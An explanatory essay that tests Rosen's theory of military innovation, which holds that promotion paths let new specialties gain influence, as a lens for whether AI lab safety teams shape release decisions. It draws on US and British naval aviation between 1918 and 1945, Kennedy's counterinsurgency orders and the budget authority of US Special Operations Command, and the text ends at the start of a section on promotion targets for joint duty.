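# Whether career paths and internal status decide if safety teams shape AI lab decisions

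## The claim that promotion decides which groups gain influence

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Each employs a group, usually called a safety team, whose main task is to study, measure or reduce harm from the lab's own models. Some members do alignment research, which aims to make a model do what its developers intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Others write the lab's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them.

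A safety team can run tests and publish papers for years without changing anything the lab does. Its influence depends on what happens when its findings conflict with something else the company wants, usually a release. Similar teams at two labs might both find, two weeks before a launch, that the new model gives a novice far more help with a dangerous task than the old one did. One lab postpones the launch, while the other adds a page to the model's documentation and ships on schedule. Since the finding is the same, the difference must come from the organisations.

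The difference between the two labs could have several obvious explanations. The head of the first team may hold formal authority, meaning a written right to approve, delay or stop a release. The first lab's chief executive may care more. The dangerous ability may worry paying customers, so that fixing it makes commercial sense, or a regulator may be watching. Research on armed forces suggests a less obvious explanation, which is that only the first lab lets people who do safety work rise to run the lab without giving that work up.

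### Rosen's account of how armed forces change

The idea comes from the Harvard political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen's 1988 article "New Ways of War" and his 1991 book *Winning the Next War*. Many scholars had explained why armies and navies resist change, but Rosen wanted to know why they sometimes change anyway. He studied twenty-one innovations, according to *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation* (Sloan, 1994), a US Navy officer's thesis that quotes the book at length. Rosen treated peacetime changes, wartime changes and the invention of new technology as separate problems with separate causes.

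The peacetime account is the relevant one for safety teams. A peacetime navy has to prepare for a war it has not seen, with no battles to show who is right. Safety teams are often in a similar position because they argue about harms from models that nobody has released yet.

Rosen defined a major innovation narrowly, as a change in how one of a military service's main combat arms fights or the creation of a new arm. Such an innovation often lowers the priority of an older mission or a once-dominant weapon. Getting better at a job that everyone already accepts is only reform, a distinction that an unsigned set of seminar notes on *Winning the Next War* explains clearly. In an AI lab, a more accurate test for dangerous abilities would be reform. Making a model's release depend on the result would be closer to an innovation, because other people would have to change their plans.

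The process starts when economic, political and technological conditions that neither the service nor its enemies control, which Rosen calls the security environment, shift enough to make old plans doubtful. In the early Cold War, for instance, the US Army faced a great increase in firepower and the prospect of nuclear attack. Its officers could not learn from past wars how to move troops under those conditions, so they used map exercises and war games to work out what helicopters might do.

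Such work produces a theory of victory, Rosen's term for an account of what the next war will look like and how officers must fight to win it. The theory competes with others, because a navy contains submariners, carrier pilots and surface commanders, and each group has its own view of how wars go and which part of the fleet wins them.

Winning that argument achieves little unless somebody turns the theory into daily tasks. Otherwise, Rosen writes in a passage quoted by Sloan, new ideas "remain abstract and may not affect the way the organization actually behaves". The US Marine Corps put its theory of amphibious assault into practice. It had a Fleet Marine Force to do the work, and its schools and manuals taught landings, whereas the Corps had previously concentrated on small wars.

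Officers who do the new tasks well then need a realistic route to the rank of general or admiral. If the new field offers no such route, able young officers will notice and go elsewhere. Even a specialty full of able people has little influence if none of them ever takes part in deciding how the service divides up its money and missions. A service can close off this route without any hostility, just by classing the new skill as a technical specialty, because it then regards the people who have it as too narrow for high command.

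Junior enthusiasts cannot build such a path for themselves. In Rosen's account, sponsors build it. These are senior officers whom the established branches already respect, who can argue for the new theory without sounding like cranks, and who have some control over promotions. Generals such as James Gavin and Hamilton Howze sponsored Army helicopters, and special aviation classes supplied officers to the new arm.

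Even with a good sponsor, the wait is long because young officers have to grow old enough to command. Rosen counted 24 years for American carrier aviation, from the first official deliberations in 1919 to settled doctrine in 1943 (cited in USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's “New Ways of War”*). The US Army's recovery after Vietnam suggests a similar pace. Nielsen's *An Army Transformed* (2010) concluded that developing and embedding a set of reforms that support one another can take several decades.

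This is why Rosen expected so little from orders. By 1967 President Lyndon Johnson disliked the way the military was fighting in Vietnam, but he did not know what it should do instead, so he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to search for imaginative ideas. Rosen drew on the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who held that officials readily obey a president when he is plainly involved, the order is unambiguous and widely known, they control everything they need to carry it out, and nobody doubts his authority to give it. A request for new ideas does not meet these conditions because it doesn't specify what to do.

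Civilian leaders are also handicapped because they have little legitimate say over who becomes a general. They can protect a promising officer for a while, but they cannot make his colleagues accept him as one of their own. President John F. Kennedy's push for counterinsurgency is Rosen's main American example of an order that a service formally obeyed but resisted in practice.

Mavericks do no better in Rosen's account. Billy Mitchell, the American general who campaigned in public for air power, attracted much attention, but Rosen cites the later air force commander Henry Arnold, who thought that Mitchell had mostly hardened resistance inside the War Department. A maverick in Rosen's sense has broken with the chain of command and so cannot promote anyone. A safety researcher who resigns and denounces the lab in the press is in roughly the same position, although they may also prompt the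 kind of outside pressure that Rosen plays down.

The step about promotion contains two arguments, one about recruitment (good people avoid dead ends) and one about power (people at the top decide things). Vincent Davis, who studied US Navy innovations in the 1960s, found that the mid-ranking officers behind them seldom thought about their own careers. Many of them suffered for it, as Sloan reports. If safety researchers are like that, a lab could fill a safety team with excellent people while offering them no prospect of promotion. The recruitment argument would then be wrong about labs, but the power argument could still be right.

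### What other scholars think drives change

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, holds nearly the opposite view. His book *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) starts from the danger a state faces when its military doctrine, its settled view of what forces to have and how to use them, fails to keep up with its adversaries or with technology. Posen doubted that officers would fix this on their own. He wrote that innovation should come mainly "when civilians with legitimate authority intervene to promote innovation". The civilians lack military knowledge, so they work through mavericks inside the service who supply it.

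In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tested two bodies of theory on Germany's Blitzkrieg, Britain's air defences and France's defensive doctrine between the world wars. They were organisation theory, in which bureaucracies protect their routines, and balance of power theory, in which states respond to threats from other states. Balance of power theory explained more, according to the MIT summary of the book.

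Posen and Rosen disagree about the Royal Air Force. Posen argues that Britain had an air defence system in the late 1930s because civilian ministers forced the RAF to care about defending the country. Rosen replies that the RAF had already built the command, communications and warning arrangements, which is why it could adopt radar so easily once radar worked. Both could well be right, with insiders building the system and ministers making it a priority. Even then, civilians would deserve more credit than Rosen gives them.

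Later evidence mostly goes against the strong form of Posen's claim. *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) compared the US Army and the Marine Corps from the end of the Second World War to 2001 and found that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for new doctrine. The Army rewrote its doctrine five times in that period, only once during a war. Nielsen similarly found that leaders inside the organisation were essential, while the effect of outside events was usually indeterminate.

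Outsiders still matter, however. Ronald Kurth, a rear admiral who wrote a doctoral thesis on Navy technology, concluded that the Navy makes radical changes only with outside political help, because it has no internal means of settling the conflicts such changes cause. Sloan reports this finding and also states that no major US Navy innovation supports Posen. These statements are compatible because Posen's claim is about who starts a change, while Kurth's is about what insiders need to finish it. Applied to a lab, Kurth's conclusion would mean that a safety team with good ideas and a decent sponsor still loses unless a regulator, a board or a large customer favors the same outcome.

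Other scholars focus on rivalry between military services, which compete for money and missions and innovate partly to avoid losing ground to each other. *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay 2016), a think-tank commentary, describes what happened when this rivalry stopped in the 1990s. As budgets fell after the Cold War, American military leaders presented a united front and accepted a plan for a force 25 percent smaller with the same structure and doctrine. Civilian attempts at more ambitious change failed for a decade. The closest parallel in the AI industry is competition between labs, or between teams within a lab for computing power. On this view, a safety team gains influence when its work helps the lab, or a faction within it, beat a rival.

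Another possible influence on innovation is culture, meaning the shared habits and assumptions that shape what members of an organisation notice and take seriously. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017), a review of the field, describes Dima Adamsky's comparison of three countries. The United States developed the information technology that changed warfare from the 1970s on. The Soviet Union, which was least able to build it, was the first to understand that it changed the character of war, and Israel was the first to use it, though only for narrow battlefield purposes. An organisation can therefore invent a technology and be slow to see what it means, which is easy to imagine at an AI lab. But Griffin complains that scholars of culture almost never claim that culture causes innovation by itself. They say it shapes changes that something else sets off, which makes their account hard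 to test against Rosen's.

All of these accounts describe change as coming from the top. Adam Grissom pointed this out in a 2006 survey that sorted the field into four schools (civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture). Griffin describes the wave of research on change from below that followed. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan constantly altered their methods, but their armies did not necessarily learn from this. Sergio Catignani, writing on the British in Afghanistan, argued that good improvisation by small units can even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn.

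Ukraine is now a much-disputed case. In February 2024, two years into the full-scale war, it created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its armed forces, building on methods that small units and volunteers had worked out with commercial drones. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, concludes in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Rosen described limits on how fast an older kind of military could change. Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe, two US Army officers, had argued differently in Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) that Ukrainian units adapt fast but the army fails to standardise what they learn, and that lasting change needs senior leaders.

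Zhuiko misreads Rosen on one point. Rosen wanted respected insiders to protect their juniors' careers and thought mavericks could not do so. Zhuiko's point about speed still holds, because two years is much shorter than 24 and AI labs move at Ukraine's pace. But it does less to weaken the claim about promotion. By creating a separate branch with its own commands and senior posts, Ukraine gave drone specialists positions to be promoted into, and it may have done so faster than Rosen thought possible.

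Scholars have mostly not judged between these accounts. Griffin calls the schools "remarkably conflict-averse" because their members add to one another's explanations and rarely set them up as competitors. Gallo combined several approaches instead of testing them against each other, and found that single-cause explanations could not account for his cases. Rosen's evidence is also narrower than his confident conclusions suggest. It is mostly American and British, and the seminar notes on *Winning the Next War* include the objection that it leans towards changes that succeeded or turned out to matter. The promotion path is best treated as one plausible cause, supported by good case studies but not decisively tested.

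### Recognising influence in a lab

No published study appears to have tested Rosen's account on AI labs. Applying it to them is an analogy, and Griffin gives reason to be careful with such analogies. Military scholars borrowed the terms "single-loop learning" (correcting errors while keeping one's goals) and "double-loop learning" (questioning the goals as well) from management theory, and some treated the first as bad and the second as good, although the original theory held that organisations need both. Rosen himself limited his claims to modern professional forces and doubted that they would carry over to the Soviet Union or Japan, both of which are closer to his cases than a software company is.

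The analogy can still be useful if it points to things one can check. The outcome to explain is influence, meaning a change in the organisation's decisions that would not have happened without the group. For example, a lab might delay a release, move money or drop a plan because of its safety team.

It is hard to show that a safety team caused a decision to change. A lab may announce a delay for safety reasons when the product was late anyway. It is just as easy to overlook a team's influence, because engineers may never propose something they know the team will object to, and then there is no record that the team stopped anything. The best evidence, which outsiders rarely get in full, is a dated record of the original plan, the team's finding and the revised plan, along with an explanation of the change from someone who was there.

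Outsiders usually get news of departures and reorganisations, which is only indirect evidence of a safety team's influence. The head of a safety team may resign because the team lost a dispute, but people also leave because a competitor offers more money or because they are tired. Someone can also quit in protest at a lab that later does what she asked. Putting a safety team under the head of research might reduce its influence, or it might give its members a part in planning the next model. The lab's next few decisions are more informative than the resignation or reorganisation itself.

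Gaining influence also doesn't guarantee better results. Kuo (2022) found in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation can make a military worse at fighting, especially when an overstretched state cuts existing forces to pay for unproven new ones. A safety team could likewise win an argument and be wrong.

With those cautions, each part of Rosen's account has a rough counterpart that outsiders can sometimes see.

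| In Rosen's account | What to look for in a lab |
|---|---|
| Structural change in the environment | New model abilities or new uses that make the lab's existing release practice look inadequate |
| Theory of victory | An account of how the lab succeeds, or fails, that gives safety work a central place and that leaders outside the safety team repeat and act on |
| New everyday tasks | Tests, reviews and monitoring that researchers and product engineers carry out for every model, as part of their ordinary jobs |
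| Promotion path | People who made their names in safety work and now run research, product or the company; safety work that counts when staff come up for promotion |
| Respected sponsor | Who heads the team, what that person did before, and to whom he or she reports |
| Control over money and missions | Reserved resources: staff, budget or computing power that others cannot take back at will |
| Generational turnover | The share of senior posts that former safety staff hold some years later |

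Who signs off a release also belongs on the list, though it tests formal authority more than careers. Sign-off is weak evidence of influence if nobody has ever withheld it. The size of a safety budget is also weak evidence. Fay notes that scholars have found little connection between a military's total resources and its willingness to innovate. In a lab, it is more useful to check whether the safety team keeps its computing power when a product group wants it.

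Several of these signs would appear even if Rosen were wrong. Suppose a safety team's work makes models more reliable and easier to sell. The lab will listen to the team and promote its members, so careers and influence will rise together without either causing the other. The order of events helps a little in telling these explanations apart. If promotion gives safety teams influence, their members should reach senior posts before the lab's decisions change.

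How long a team's influence lasts is more useful for telling these explanations apart. Influence that depends on a chief executive's sympathy should fade when that person leaves or changes their mind, and influence that depends on outside pressure should rise and fall with lawsuits, bills and headlines. If commercial usefulness is the cause, the team should win when safety helps sales and lose when it would prevent a launch. If formal authority is the cause, even a low-status team with no prospects of promotion should keep stopping releases year after year, because the rules let it. Rosen's account would be supported by a team that keeps winning arguments after its first sponsor has gone, even when the lab has to give something up, because people who came up through safety work by then hold the posts where the lab makes its decisions.

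## Naval aviation in the United States and Britain, 1918 to 1945

At the end of the First World War, Britain led the world in flying aircraft from ships, and American designers were working from British plans. By 1945 the positions had reversed. The largest fleet the Royal Navy assembled during the Second World War served off Okinawa as a single task force of the US Pacific Fleet, and most of its aircraft were American (Lockhart, 2018, *Naval Aviation Development in World War II*). Its crews had needed about a year to get used to American carrier methods, according to Tritten (1994, *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy*).

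The American and British navies are probably the best case for Rosen's claim about promotion. They began with much the same equipment but handled their flyers' careers in nearly opposite ways. An American officer who learned to fly stayed in the Navy and could hope to command a carrier, while a British officer usually had to join a different service.

### How American flyers got a route to command

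The US Navy had an aviation office from 1910, but it had little standing. All of its heads listed by the Naval History and Heritage Command were captains. In July 1921 Congress replaced the office with a Bureau of Aeronautics, equal in status to the bureaus responsible for guns and engines. The chiefs of these bureaus were rear admirals, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute only seven posts in the Navy carried a higher rank.

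William Moffett, the first chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, was the kind of sponsor Rosen had in mind. He had commanded a battleship, and other battleship officers regarded him as one of their own. He ran the bureau from 1921 until his death in 1933. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, thinks this long tenure let him build goodwill with Congress and senior admirals, protect officers who were experimenting, and influence junior officers' promotions.

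Moffett was also tactful. He told Congress that aircraft would mainly help the battleships, by scouting and reporting where their shells fell, and he mentioned carrier raids as a secondary use. *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019) reports that some historians suspect Moffett of hiding a bolder vision to avoid alarming the battleship admirals. In *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (1997), Jack Ivy, a US Air Force officer, credits the Navy's acceptance of aviation to Moffett's leadership and understanding of his organisation, and blames Billy Mitchell for the lack of an independent American air force between the wars.

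The bureau had formal authority over the design, building and repair of naval aircraft. It also controlled its own funds, so it could keep improving engines and the wires that stop landing aircraft without having to win the same budget argument every year. It had less power over careers. It could recommend who should train or serve in aviation, but another bureau decided.

The 1921 law required the chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics and at least 70 percent of its officers to be either pilots or observers. The observer option let senior officers officially join the flyers without learning to pilot an aeroplane. Moffett, the bureau's chief, took the observer's course in his fifties and in June 1922 became the first officer to qualify as an observer.

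The second rule came on 24 June 1926, when Congress reserved the command of naval air stations, flying schools and tactical flying units for qualified pilots. Only pilots and observers could command carriers and seaplane tenders. A board appointed by President Calvin Coolidge had earlier advised against a separate air force but wanted aviation better represented in commands.

The carriers mattered most, because an American naval officer needed time at sea to become an admiral. During the war, Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, insisted that nobody become an admiral without having commanded a battleship, carrier or heavy cruiser. Without carriers, a flyer who spent his whole career with aircraft could not meet a rule like that, as no sensible navy would give him a battleship. The 1926 law made most of his competitors ineligible to command carriers. Most aviators also kept doing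 ordinary tours aboard ship, which presumably made it harder for a selection board to dismiss them as technicians.

Carrier command seems to have soon become respectable. TIME's *Army & Navy* reported that in about 1928 a selection board passed over ten of the first fifteen eligible captains and picked only five new rear admirals. One was the captain of the new carrier *Lexington*, and another was Thomas Craven, who had run naval aviation just before Moffett. Two men are a tiny sample, but a post in aviation evidently did not end an officer's career.

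War games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, also gave the flyers something specific to argue for. In the early 1920s, players found that a carrier's power comes in pulses, that the number of aircraft in the air at once matters a great deal, and that the side that strikes first should attack the enemy's carriers. In 1925 Moffett gave the experimental carrier *Langley* to Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department. Officers aboard doubted that the ship could safely operate more than 12 aircraft, but Reeves raised the number to at least 42. In a 1929 exercise he took the much larger *Saratoga* away from the battle fleet and launched 83 aircraft in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled the ship sunk several times afterwards, but senior admirals praised the operation.

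Outsiders helped naval aviation more than Rosen's theory would suggest, since Congress wrote the flyers' route to command into law. Mitchell's campaign probably helped too. He caused resentment in the Army, but van Tol argues that he forced the Navy's aviators to demonstrate their case at sea. Congress could not make a selection board choose an aviator, however, so the law would have achieved much less without officers like Moffett and Reeves.

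### What the Royal Navy lost in 1918

Britain merged its naval and army air services into the Royal Air Force in April 1918. The Admiralty, preoccupied with German submarines and the chance of a great fleet battle, put up only minor opposition. The navy's flyers transferred as a group, including those who had begun to attack ships and shore targets from the sea. The navy thus lost the men who might have led its aviation as Moffett and Reeves did in the U.S. Navy.

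Young British men who wanted to fly joined the RAF, which justified its existence as a separate service by strategic bombing, and where officers got ahead by believing in it. Specialists in flying over the sea were not usually promoted quickly. Tritten finds that naval officers attached to the Fleet Air Arm, as Britain called its carrier squadrons, had no serious path for advancement within the Royal Navy either. He says that no naval officer commanded even a flight, a unit of a few aircraft, until 1927. By then Congress had reserved command of American carriers for aviators.

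The Admiralty regained control of the Fleet Air Arm in May 1939, less than four months before the war. It had few senior officers who had flown, and many of those were observers, not pilots. Lockhart cites a book by Henry Adlam, a wartime Fleet Air Arm pilot, who blamed senior officers' ignorance of flying for bad decisions. For instance, the Navy insisted on a second crewman in its fighters, which limited their performance, and used a naval version of the Spitfire that often crashed on deck. Adlam had an obvious interest in the argument, but the fleet's later reliance on American fighters suggests that he was right about the aircraft.

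British flyers still had major successes. In November 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, they attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put half its battleships out of action, losing two aircraft. Yet in 1941 Admiral Sir Reginald Bacon acknowledged the raid in a book on naval strategy and continued to describe the aeroplane as an auxiliary. Officers in a specialty without a promotion path can evidently fight very well, but they may have trouble getting the service to reflect their successes in its general plans.

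### Whether careers explain the British decline

The effect of careers is hard to isolate in this comparison because the 1918 merger changed almost everything at once. The Royal Navy lost control of its flyers' careers, aircraft design and the money to buy aircraft, along with most chances to experiment. The RAF consistently opposed carriers with room for more aircraft, since any aircraft bought for the Navy would come out of the same small budget as its bombers. If Britain had given its naval flyers excellent career prospects but left the RAF in charge of buying their aircraft, they would probably still have gone to war in poor ones. However, a few admirals who had flown might have complained more about the aircraft during the 1930s.

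Budget limits separately hurt British naval aviation. The Royal Navy had built its first carriers before anyone knew what a carrier needed, while the US Navy benefited from starting later. The British could not afford to replace their early carriers, which could operate only a few aircraft, and they based their ideas about carrier flying on those ships.

Treaty limits are a weaker explanation. The Washington Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships and allowed Britain and the United States the same total carrier tonnage, 135,000 tons each. The treaty did help the Americans by accident. They had two unfinished battle cruisers that they would otherwise have had to scrap, and they converted them into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, each able to carry more than 80 aircraft. Van Tol adds that without the treaty, a race to build battleships might have used up the money for carriers.

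Geography led the two navies to build different carriers. American planners had to think about fighting Japan across the Pacific, where they would need to bring their own air power. The British expected to operate in the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based bombers, so they armoured their flight decks and accepted smaller air groups. Will Edwards, in a history of American carrier operations, calculates that by 1941 the US Navy had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of carrier, while the British had one for every 1,430 tons. He uses the gap to illustrate the value of aircraft designed to the Bureau of Aeronautics' own requirements, but some of it must come from the British armour. The armour was a reasonable choice, as British carriers hit by Japanese suicide aircraft in 1945 were working again within hours.

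Britain still had clever people after the war. The British were first to develop the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror that guides a pilot down to the ship, and the US Navy copied all three, according to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011). By then the Fleet Air Arm had been back under the Royal Navy for several years, so the timing fits an explanation based on RAF control at least as well as one based on careers.

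RAF control therefore looks like the best single explanation, with the loss of careers as one of the ways it did harm. Two navies are too few to show how much of the harm came from lost careers.

### Promotion before or after success

The American record is a better test because we can compare when flyers reached high rank with when carriers became important.

By about 1928 five American admirals had qualified as pilots or observers, but officers who had spent their whole careers in flying were still far too junior for flag rank, meaning admiral of any grade. Defense Media Network calls John Towers the first naval aviator to reach flag rank, when he took over the Bureau of Aeronautics in June 1939. That is true only if one excludes officers who learned to fly late in their careers. King had qualified as a pilot at 48 and was already a rear admiral when he succeeded Moffett in 1933. William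 Halsey, later the most famous American carrier commander, learned to fly at 52. Edwards counts just two career aviators among the Navy's admirals shortly before Pearl Harbor, and he thinks many of the latecomers took up flying to further their careers.

The first people to benefit from the 1926 law were mostly ambitious surface officers who converted to aviation. This isn't quite what Rosen described, but it does show that the posts were worth having. Something similar could happen in an AI lab that reserved senior posts for people with safety experience. Successful product managers might spend a year on a safety team to qualify. The team would then gain allies with high status in the lab, but its long-serving researchers would remain in the same posts.

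In late 1943 TIME published figures for all 202 flag officers of the line, the branch of the Navy that commands ships.

| Rank | Officers | Pilots | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Vice admiral | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| Rear admiral | 153 | 33 | 2 |
| Commodore | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 202 | 46 | 3 |

Pilots made up 23 percent of the total, or 26 percent excluding the 27 officers restricted to engineering duty. That is a large share for a specialty whose first carrier had entered service only 21 years earlier. But the figures include both career flyers and officers who learned to fly late in their careers, such as King and Halsey, the two full admirals who could fly.

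Carriers had become central by then, largely through events the Navy had not planned. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) notes that the Navy had seven carriers before Pearl Harbor but still regarded them as support for the battleships. The Japanese attack in December 1941 crippled the Pacific battleship fleet and left the carriers as the main offensive force. The Navy still did not know how to use several carriers together. It worked that out after heavy losses around Guadalcanal in late 1942, issued new fleet doctrine in mid-1943, and had it working properly by early 1944.

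Career flyers still felt passed over in the autumn of 1942. TIME's *Battle Lost* reported that the Navy had made Towers a vice admiral and moved him from Washington to the Pacific, where other admirals commanded the carriers at sea. His successor at the bureau was John McCain, who had trained as a pilot at 52. The magazine estimated that about a dozen career flyers had the age and experience for top jobs, and said only Towers had got one. It concluded that the airmen had "lost the battle decisively in Washington" just as they were winning it at sea.

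Naval aviators were still complaining two years later. Around the winter of 1944–45, TIME reported that an upcoming list of promotions to the highest ranks included none of them. They blamed King, whom the younger flyers regarded as a battleship admiral even though he was a qualified aviator. Flyers had fewer grievances in the Pacific, where admirals who did not fly had airmen as their chiefs of staff. Aviators gained top posts in Washington only after the war. Around December 1945, TIME reported that DeWitt Ramsey, an aviator since 1916, would become the Navy's second-ranking officer, and that Arthur Radford, another early flyer, would take charge of naval aviation.

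Career flyers reached the top posts after naval aviation had succeeded in battle. Some of this delay was due to ordinary seniority, since a man who learned to fly at 25 in 1916 was only 50 in 1941, and the admirals of 1943 averaged about 57. Because of the delay, the presence of career flyers in high command cannot explain why the Navy built carriers or came to depend on them.

Reeves also fits the theory poorly. He had made his name with carriers and rose to command the entire US Fleet in the mid-1930s. If power at the top were enough, the Navy should then have worked out how to fight with several carriers together. Van Tol finds no record that the War College even gamed the question in those years, and calls this puzzling. Reeves had few carriers to experiment with, and the aircraft of the time struggled to sink a well-defended battleship, so he may have thought it too early. King was cautious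 too, and his 1939 guidance warned against using carriers for sustained attacks.

Some of the officers who pushed for change were not flyers. Jones names Chester Nimitz, Frederick Sherman, Halsey, Frank Jack Fletcher and Marc Mitscher as the most important reformers after the setbacks of 1942. Nimitz and Fletcher did not fly, Halsey and Sherman had learned to fly late, and only Mitscher had spent his career in aviation. Edwards argues that the Navy needed more aviators among its admirals to overcome the battleship faction, and reports the aviators' complaint that Fletcher wasted a chance to attack in the Coral Sea in May 1942. But he grants that Fletcher was right to put the defence of Port Moresby first, and that there was little to criticise in his command at Midway a month later, when the Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

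The US Army, by contrast, had put its flyers in a semi-independent corps in 1926, which Ivy describes as a rejection of aviation. Yet by the winter of 1944–45 those flyers had more prestige at headquarters than the Navy's did, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wanted equal proportions of air and ground generals on his staff. Keeping a specialty inside the main organisation may help it change what everyone else does, while a separate branch gets its own people promoted faster. Marshall's sympathy also matters here, since a less friendly chief might have used the separation to ignore the flyers.

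From 1926, the promotion path let American flyers expect a command while remaining proper naval officers, which gave people like Towers, Mitscher and Radford a reason to stay. When the battleships were gone, the Navy had experienced aviators to lead squadrons, carriers and eventually whole task forces, and Britain had far fewer. American naval aviation gained a great deal from a secure route to the middle and upper ranks, years before aviators held the top posts, but it also needed outside sponsors, an act of Congress and a disaster that discredited the alternative.

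## Change imposed by civilian leaders: counterinsurgency, special operations, joint duty and drone pilots

The American naval flyers of the 1920s had the support of Congress, but also of Moffett, whom the battleship admirals trusted. A harder test of Posen's view that civilians are the main source of military change would be a case in which politicians wanted something that the services had mostly not chosen for themselves. Four American cases since 1961 come close. President Kennedy gave orders on counterinsurgency. Congress gave special operations forces their own budget, and it set promotion targets for officers who worked outside their own service. Defense Secretary Robert Gates demanded more drone patrols.

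### Kennedy's orders on counterinsurgency

Kennedy took office in 1961 expecting the United States to face guerrillas more often than Soviet tank divisions. He wanted the Army to learn counterinsurgency, which means defeating a guerrilla movement largely by protecting the population and strengthening the local government. He enlarged the Special Forces and sent more military advisers to South Vietnam, where the American contingent grew from under a thousand to about 16,000 by his death in November 1963.

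The Army added courses and manuals and supplied the advisers, but it did not make advising a good career move. An infantry officer who hoped to become a general needed to command American troops, and a year coaching a South Vietnamese battalion did little for his chances of promotion. *Winning the Next War* groups this failure with that of British carrier aviation, because both had outside support but no lasting promotion path inside the service. When American combat units arrived in 1965, they mostly looked for enemy forces and tried to destroy them with heavy firepower.

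The Army adopted helicopters on a large scale after Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, pressed it to do so. In Rosen's account, McNamara's memos only sped up work that Gavin and Howze had already begun. The same civilians were pressing the Army to take up counterinsurgency in those years, but they got lasting change with helicopters, where respected generals were already building careers around the idea. Helicopters also suited what the Army already believed about war, because they carried infantry to a battle faster, whereas counterinsurgency often meant avoiding big battles. Professional belief therefore explains the difference about as well as careers do.

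Andrew Krepinevich, in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986), mainly blames the Army's settled belief in conventional battle and firepower. But Harry Summers, an Army colonel, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that the United States had paid too much attention to the guerrillas and too little to North Vietnam, whose regular army eventually won the war. If Summers is right, promoting more counterinsurgency officers could have made things worse. Better advisers might also have failed because South Vietnam's governments were weak. The promotion theory may therefore explain why the Army changed so little without explaining why the war went badly.

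Kennedy was also president for less than three years. A captain who took up counterinsurgency in 1961 would still have been far too junior to be a general when the last American combat troops left Vietnam in the early 1970s. So the case is good evidence that a president cannot change how the military fights just by asking, but weaker evidence that better promotion prospects for counterinsurgency officers would have changed it.

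### A command with its own money

In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed at a desert landing site known as Desert One, and eight servicemen died. The rescuers came from several services that shared no permanent headquarters. Special operations units such as the Army's Special Forces and the Navy's SEALs belonged to services that often regarded them as marginal and could cut their funding when budgets tightened.

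Congress removed much of that power in 1986. An amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen led to the creation of the US Special Operations Command under an officer with four stars, the highest peacetime rank. Cohen recalled in Defense Media Network's *The Title 10 Budget Line Sharpening the SOF Spear* that he wanted a commander "with budget authority that could not be shoved aside" by the services.

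The special operations budget line is Major Force Program 11, one of the broad programmes into which the Pentagon groups its spending. The services and defence agencies used to manage it piecemeal, but the new arrangement required them to hand it over to the command. LMI's *Providing Resources for Special Operations Forces* called this unprecedented in the history of the Defense Department.

The command's money pays for things that only special operations forces need, while the services keep supplying what their other troops also use. For instance, the Air Force may buy an ordinary C-130 transport aircraft, and the command then pays for the weapons and navigation systems that make it a gunship. *Special Operations Forces* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains that the commander also has legal authority to buy equipment. In the Army, Navy and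 Air Force, that authority belongs to civilian secretaries. The law also lets the command represent itself when a service buys something for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities*.

The command still depends on the services for some things. Its officials told GAO that an underwater drone was more than two years late, partly because of Navy-funded production work that they did not control. An AI safety team with its own budget could have the same problem if it relied on another group's engineers to run its tests.

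The command grew most after the attacks of September 2001. By the 2012 financial year its budget had nearly tripled and its manpower had almost doubled. In March 2026 its commander said it made up 3 percent of American military forces and received under 2 percent of the defence budget. The budget line does not fully explain the growth, which came 15 years after the law, and the hunt for al-Qaeda would have created demand for commandos under any arrangement. It probably kept the units, their equipment and their planners ready until they were needed. Defense Media Network says the 1986 laws and later legislation made special operations in effect a fifth military service.

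The law also put a four-star post at the top of the specialty. Hugh Shelton went from running the command to chairing the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1997, which made him the country's highest-ranking military officer. Peter Schoomaker, who had led the Army's Delta Force and later the command, became the Army's chief of staff in 2003. His appointment still needed a civilian's help, because Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld brought him out of retirement for the job. The specialty gained money and rank together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

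A second office that Congress created the same year helps to separate them. This was an assistant secretary of defence, a civilian who was supposed to supervise special operations. In 2016 Congress strengthened the post to make its holder act rather like the civilian head of a service. The holder reports directly to the defence secretary but has no authority over the command's purchases.

In 2026 GAO found that the assistant secretary's office could not oversee the command's purchases effectively. In February 2025 the command's head of purchasing barred the office's staff from a briefing on a programme they had singled out for special attention. In November the staff learned of a two-day meeting about another such programme only after it had ended. The command's officials replied that in the first case they had shared the same information as before, and that the second meeting involved sensitive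 talks with contractors. The office also had only two Pentagon posts for monitoring more than 80 programmes, and 13 people had held the assistant secretary's job since 2017.

The assistant secretary had a senior title, a legal mandate and a direct line to the top of the department. The commander under the assistant secretary's oversight had all of these plus money and a large staff, and could largely decide what the assistant secretary saw. A head of safety at an AI lab who learns about launch meetings after they happen is in much the same position as the assistant secretary.

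### Promotion targets for joint duty

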